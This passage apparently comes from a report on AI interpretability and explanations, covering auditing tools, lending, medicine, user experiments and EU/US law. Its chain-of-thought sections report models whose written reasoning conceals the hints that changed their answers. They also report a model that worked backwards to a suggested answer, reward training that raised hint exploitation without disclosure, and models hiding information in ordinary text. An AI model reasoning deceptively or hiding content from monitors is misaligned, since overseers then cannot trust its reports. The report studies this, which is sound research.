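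Researchers have also begun to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a way to translate between the two networks' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse network's internal numbers from representing a double quotation mark to representing a single one, and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on a different task.

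### Do internal tools beat asking the model?

An auditor who wants to know why a model made a decision could ask it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pando* whether tools that inspect a model's internals reveal anything that asking does not. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to follow its own decision tree for questions such as whether to buy a car. Every case had ten fields, such as colour or price, and the tree used between one and four of them. A third of the copies also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons based on irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to give reasons.

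A more capable language model acted as the auditor. It received ten of a copy's decisions and, in some tests, the copy's explanations or the output of one internal tool. It then wrote down the rule the copy appeared to be following. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the share of those cases in which the rule correctly predicted the copy's decision.

| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | Copies that gave no reasons | Copies that gave true reasons | Copies that gave false reasons |
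|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

(Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.)

Asking the copies for their reasons worked best when those reasons were true, but was slightly worse than not asking when they were false. Relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution, helped in all three groups. Circuit tracing, the approach behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did sparse autoencoders, which also replace neurons with units that are easier to label.

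Zhong and colleagues also found a likely reason for the difference. Scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether a field was part of the hidden rule, while scores from most of the other tools depended more on which field it was, regardless of whether the copy used it. A tool can therefore correctly detect that a network represents a car's colour without showing whether colour affects the decision.

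Even the best internal tool had only a small advantage. A simple program used only the ten decisions and the fact that the hidden rules were decision trees. It scored 78.5% on the copies that gave false reasons, almost the same as relevance patching. When Zhong and colleagues set an AI agent to improve the tools, it ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and gained only another point or two.

These results may understate how well circuit tracing works. It used units from an existing library, which may not have captured the rules well because the rules were added to the model late. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a small model with planted rules may not represent real audits, where the auditor can choose what to ask. But they argue that real audits should mostly be harder, because nobody has labelled the relevant fields in advance.

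### Chain-of-thought reasoning

The explanations in *Pando*, like the account of adding 36 and 59, came after the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out its steps before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use the text to store intermediate results. Models that work this way answer more questions correctly. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought by rewarding good results.

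Anyone can read the reasoning steps a model writes out, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards the answer, which the model may reach in a way the steps do not describe. The paper makes the same objection to a newer tool that describes a network's internal state in words. Training rewards those descriptions for containing enough information to reconstruct the state, and a description can contain that information without being a faithful explanation.

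### The hint test

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question first without the hint, then with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

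The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was faithful.

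Attribution graphs have shown one such case in a model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and told it that somebody had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning led to those instead.

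Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable parameters, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. On average, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model, and a model's size did not predict its rate well. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint.

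| Hint | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to include.)

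Young's results are not strong evidence that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one, but Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a looser standard. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. A method that relied mainly on keywords found that the reasoning mentioned the professor in 97.3% of cases. The judge used for the table, another language model, classified the reasoning as *depending* on the professor's opinion in only 53.9%.

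Chance may also have lowered the rates at which explanations mentioned the hint, because a model that is unsure of an answer may switch regardless of the hint. Answers switched 650 times after a reminder of a previous answer and 186 times after the wrong answer was moved to the top of the list. If 186 of the 650 switches were also due to chance, and none of their explanations mentioned the hint, the rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Explanations for about half of the influenced answers would still omit the hint.

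People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who can also read its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a model followed a hint, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged it. If the second bank used such a model and sent applicants only the final answer, its letters could omit reasons that bank staff could read in the log.

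Young reports that in another experiment by Chen and colleagues, rewarding models for their results led them to exploit hints more often, but they still mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Some researchers think the hint test sets the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can act through the written reasoning even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. In one example, a hint led the model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be unobstructed, which supported the hinted answer. In another, the model skipped over the correct options. The written steps were then part of how the model reached its answer, and changing them could have changed the result.

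This is a fair point about cause and effect, but it does little to help someone who needs an explanation. A reader of the first example could follow every step and spot the strange interpretation without learning that the hint was the reason for it. Suppose a loan officer dislikes an applicant, looks for weaknesses in the application, finds a late payment and refuses the loan because of it. The late payment was part of the officer's reasoning, but the applicant would still want to know about the dislike.

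### When the model needs to write

A hint gives the model an answer, so the model can use it without writing anything down. But when a model can't do a long calculation without writing down its intermediate results, a reader can find those results in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argued that written reasoning can be very useful for detecting misbehaviour even if it does not exactly match a model's internal computation.

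Researchers can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, measures their effect on what the model writes next, and concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. The low faithfulness rates in the hint test are therefore a poor guide to hard problems, and findings of faithful reasoning on hard problems may not hold for easy ones.

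Even when a model relies on its written reasoning, that text may be hard to interpret. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites an argument that written reasoning is best seen as working memory rather than a message to a reader. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so some steps may be irrelevant. Most tests judge a whole response and don't show which steps mattered. Young adds that models can hide information in ordinary-looking text, as Roger and Greenblatt demonstrated. When they do, a human reader could miss even the necessary steps.

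A language model can probably make a loan decision based on a few features without writing out its reasoning, so a bank could not assume that a fluent explanation had affected the decision. The bank could test this by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the decision changed, but it would have to run the test on its own model and its own kind of case.

Another option is to make the written steps produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which ordinary software then runs. Anyone who can read code can follow the calculation exactly, as doctors could follow MYCIN's rules. But the translation step is still learned and leaves no readable trace, and the method does not work for open-ended questions that can't be written as a program.

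## Is tested accuracy enough without an explanation?

A bank can count how often a model is right without knowing how it reaches its outputs. If the second bank's model accurately predicts repayment on loans outside its training data, the bank may not need an explanation. Forecasters already use DeepMind's hurricane model because of its tested accuracy, although the company cannot fully explain why it works so well.

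### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

People who think tested accuracy is enough often point to medicine, where doctors have relied on how patients respond to drugs before understanding how the drugs work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the reason it works is still uncertain.

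Patients have sometimes suffered when doctors trusted a theory ahead of results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. These people developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and most of those had a plausible theory behind them.

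Structural engineers can show in advance that a bridge will stand because their theory of loads and materials is complete enough. Where theory is as patchy as it is in medicine, a good explanation is weak evidence that a treatment or a model works, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain means missing more diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against critics who have called this preference a "lethal prejudice".

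The critics also read the asthma example differently. The pneumonia model was right that patients with asthma were less likely to die under ordinary hospital care. Using that prediction to decide who could safely go home would have been a mistake, because that decision depends on what would happen without the care. A readable model can even make this mistake more likely, since people who see a clear pattern may take it for a cause. The critics would treat a model like a drug, approving it for a stated use, testing it in that use and continuing to check it afterwards. The FDA's change control plans already work somewhat like this.

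Doboszewski and Elder (2026) reach a similar conclusion about astronomy in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Radio telescopes collect so little of the signal from a black hole that many different images fit the data, and astronomers use algorithms to choose among them. Doboszewski and Elder argue that a learned model could be one of these algorithms, but that astronomers should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. They see little need to make the model explainable where such checks exist.

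### What a trial leaves out

Hurricane forecasts meet that condition easily, because the storm arrives within days and everyone can see where it went. A bank gets much poorer feedback, because it learns whether the people it approved repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. If its model wrongly turns away everyone on short contracts, the bank's later loan records will contain no sign of the error. The bank could run something like a drug trial by approving a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

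A trial also measures accuracy only under the conditions tested. The pneumonia network had an excellent score at the two hospitals that supplied its training data and a much lower one in Indiana. Defenders of testing accept this and would use a model only in conditions where it has passed, but hospitals and economies differ in too many ways to test them all. Knowing what a model relies on helps people choose which differences to test. Once researchers suspected that the network was identifying the hospital, they knew to vary the mix of X-rays.

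Moreover, accuracy describes a group. Suppose the second bank's model is right about 92% of applicants. A refused applicant can't tell from this whether they are among the other 8%. If the bank says it refused them because of a default, they can check the credit file and may find that the default belongs to somebody with the same name. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis, even though they think critics expect too much of machines.

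### Do people explain their own decisions any better?

Zerilli and colleagues object to a double standard. Judges and loan officers can give reasons, but those reasons are often not what produced the decision. People act on hunches and first impressions, are frequently wrong about their own motives, and invent justifications afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, though no officer would give that reason in a refusal letter.

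Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of explaining behaviour. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, her friends are satisfied to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. They don't ask about the state of her neurons, and knowing it wouldn't help them. Zerilli and colleagues want a decision program to be explained in the same way, by giving a few main factors in ordinary terms instead of describing its internal workings. They support a legal right to explanation, so their dispute with the critics is about what form the explanation should take. They mainly object to the kind of rule that a UK House of Lords committee proposed in 2018, which could have delayed the use of neural networks in important decisions until "thorough explanations" were possible.

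People seem to apply a double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues, who attribute it to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that a higher standard for machines can be justified even if people are just as opaque. Human thinking evolved slowly and works much the same way from person to person, so we have a good idea of how it goes wrong. AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. One of Hill's examples is an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal, which no human official would do. A more ordinary one is discrimination. An officer's prejudice is likely to take a familiar form, whereas a model might disadvantage people in a way nobody has thought to look for.

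This argument depends on how well the model has been tested. Unfamiliar errors are a good reason to demand more evidence about a new system. A large test on many kinds of applicant might reveal those errors, but a list of the main factors behind a decision might not.

Another reply is that people can answer questions about their reasons, but a model can be questioned too. An applicant can ask the officer at the first bank whether a default caused by a postal strike would count, and a manager can hold the officer to that answer in the next case. With a model, the bank can change one fact in the application and run it again, which will usually give a more dependable answer than a person could give about a hypothetical case. The applicant can't do this without the bank's help, so lack of access is a bigger obstacle here than the form of the model.

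### False assurance

Post-hoc explanations let the bank keep its accurate model and give the applicant reasons, but Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that in medicine they may be worse than nothing. The reasons in such an explanation need not be the ones behind the prediction, so a doctor who reads it gains what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They expect this to make doctors overconfident. The explanation could also mislead people investigating a mistake, because they would be examining an approximation of the model that made it.

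Babic and colleagues think regulators should ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and that at least some of the riskier devices should go through clinical trials. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. They do not object to interpretable models, or to researchers using post-hoc explanations to generate ideas for testing. For some decisions, they would even give up accuracy. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to help decide which patients get one, they think the model should be interpretable, with rules fixed in advance, because the patients are owed a fair procedure. Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions generally.

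A loan refusal is more like the dialysis case than like a diagnosis. The patient and the doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, but the bank and the applicant have different interests, so the applicant has little reason to accept the bank's word that its model is accurate on average.

### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations make people overconfident. An explanation might help someone predict what a model will do, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its advice, but an explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

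Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most were given a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some of them could see its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Both versions of the model made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

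Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following them more closely would have made participants more accurate, because the model was better than its users on ordinary apartments.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two or three bathrooms. People who could see this coefficient corrected the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, which was a real sale, they also made less accurate estimates, and people with no model made the most accurate ones. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave similar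 results.

The model was itself interpretable, so a poor approximation can't explain the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients nearly vanished. Both results are consistent with the suspicion. However, the participants were not property experts, and a professional might have noticed the odd apartment's three bathrooms without a note.

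### Explanations that persuade

Post-hoc explanations had looked more promising, because several studies had found that people decided better with them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, participants identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would have improved their scores, and letting the AI decide alone would have improved accuracy further.

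Their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words in the review that LIME had found most influential. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and participants needed to score above 90% to earn a bonus, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

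On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME's explanation was added. The small drop could be chance, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Explaining the AI's recommendation tended to help when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it on the book reviews. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting phrases that a person had picked out as convincing, but this made no significant improvement, so better highlighting would probably not have solved the problem.

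### Has newer work changed the picture?

The broadest recent evidence is a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). On average, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but the explanations added little benefit beyond the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

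Two experiments report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without a written rationale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. The table shows how often participants in the first experiment followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice, and how accurate participants were in the second.

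| Experiment | AI right, no explanation | AI right, with explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% | 74.6% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | 64.8% | 62.0% | 33.7% | 33.7% |

The only clear change is the rise from 69.9% to 74.6%. People benefited because they accepted good advice more often, but there is no sign that they got better at spotting bad advice. How much they gain overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If we take both changes in the top row at face value, explanations would add about 3.3 percentage points to people's accuracy if the AI were right 80% of the time, but only 1.2 points if it were right half the time.

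*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict and certainty, and the documents behind the verdict. One group also saw which parts of the evidence had most influenced the verdict, another saw which parts had most influenced the AI's certainty, and a third got no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice or how much they trusted the AI. In the group without an explanation, almost everyone who described their approach mentioned using the documents. If people can check an AI's verdict on a factual claim, they may not need an explanation of the AI.

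Better understanding can even accompany worse judgement. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a chatbot that answers questions about a model, and found that gains in people's understanding and trust partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. These are correlations, and participants who scored higher on an objective measure of how well they understood the model's features also performed better with it. The feeling of understanding a model may be the greater danger, as Babic and colleagues feared.

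*Knowing (Not) to Know* also reports positive results, from two experiments in which experts could hand each prediction over to an AI or make it themselves. Those who received an explanation of the AI's general logic before seeing any particular case judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. These effects appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

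Medical studies often appear more favourable to explanations. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions found an improvement. In one, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmaps. But most of these studies compared doctors' performance before and after AI assistance, or looked at their agreement with the AI. If doctors receive a prediction and an explanation together, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the explanation contributed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a better-designed study, which deliberately varied whether the AI's advice was correct and found that explanations did improve clinicians' overall performance.

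The effect of explanations seems to depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. One possible reading of both findings is that explanations mostly persuade and novices are easier to persuade, so novices gain more when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong.

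### Legal duties to keep records and give reasons

A refused applicant isn't using the model to make a decision, so these experiments are a poor guide to what the applicant should be told. Some laws on this question require a record of what happened, which a black box can supply as easily as a rule-based system can, while others require reasons for the decision.

| Rule | What the organisation must provide | Record or reasons? |
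|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | A system that automatically logs events while it runs | Record |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let the user of a system, such as a bank, interpret its output | Neither, for a single decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for the person affected | Reasons |
| EU GDPR, Article 15 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions | Reasons |
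| US Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, and retention of the file | Both |

Articles 12, 13 and 86 of the AI Act apply to systems the law calls high-risk, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. All three were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a separate chapter and keeps the original date, but it may have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

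That other law is mainly the GDPR. Lawyers argued for years about whether it contained a right to explanation, because the words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in its non-binding preamble. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had made that assessment.

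The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the applicant could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

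A full log of the second bank's calculations could therefore help it meet Article 12 without satisfying Article 15. The reverse could also happen if a bank sent a clear letter but kept no record that would let anyone check it.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which was the only explanation the second bank could truthfully give without further analysis. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. Lenders must also keep the application and the notice for 25 months.

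For a scorecard, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. A black box has no points to compare, so the lender must choose a post-hoc method, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. A lender could therefore follow the rule in good faith and still send an applicant a reason that had little to do with the decision.

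### How finance professionals rank accuracy and explanations

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly at European institutions, to rank accuracy, compliance with regulations, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else matters. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding came next, because colleagues would not use a system they could not follow or defend. Cost and speed mattered mainly as practical limits.

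These rankings came from interviews, and Evite and colleagues ran no statistics on them, so the exact order means little. The categories also overlap, since two interviewees saw explanations partly as a form of compliance. One said explainability was mostly for the regulator, and the other, who certifies AI systems, said a system without it would not get approval.

The available explanations were not always useful. A developer at one bank showed SHAP plots to colleagues on the business side, but they were used to regression coefficients and could not understand the plots, so the developer had to put them into words. The model, which ran in Asia and used signals such as how often a customer logged in to the bank's app, was a commercial success and helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. Two interviewees from another bank said European supervisors would not allow black boxes in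 such decisions, whereas a vendor in a less strictly regulated market said regulators there rarely asked how a model worked.
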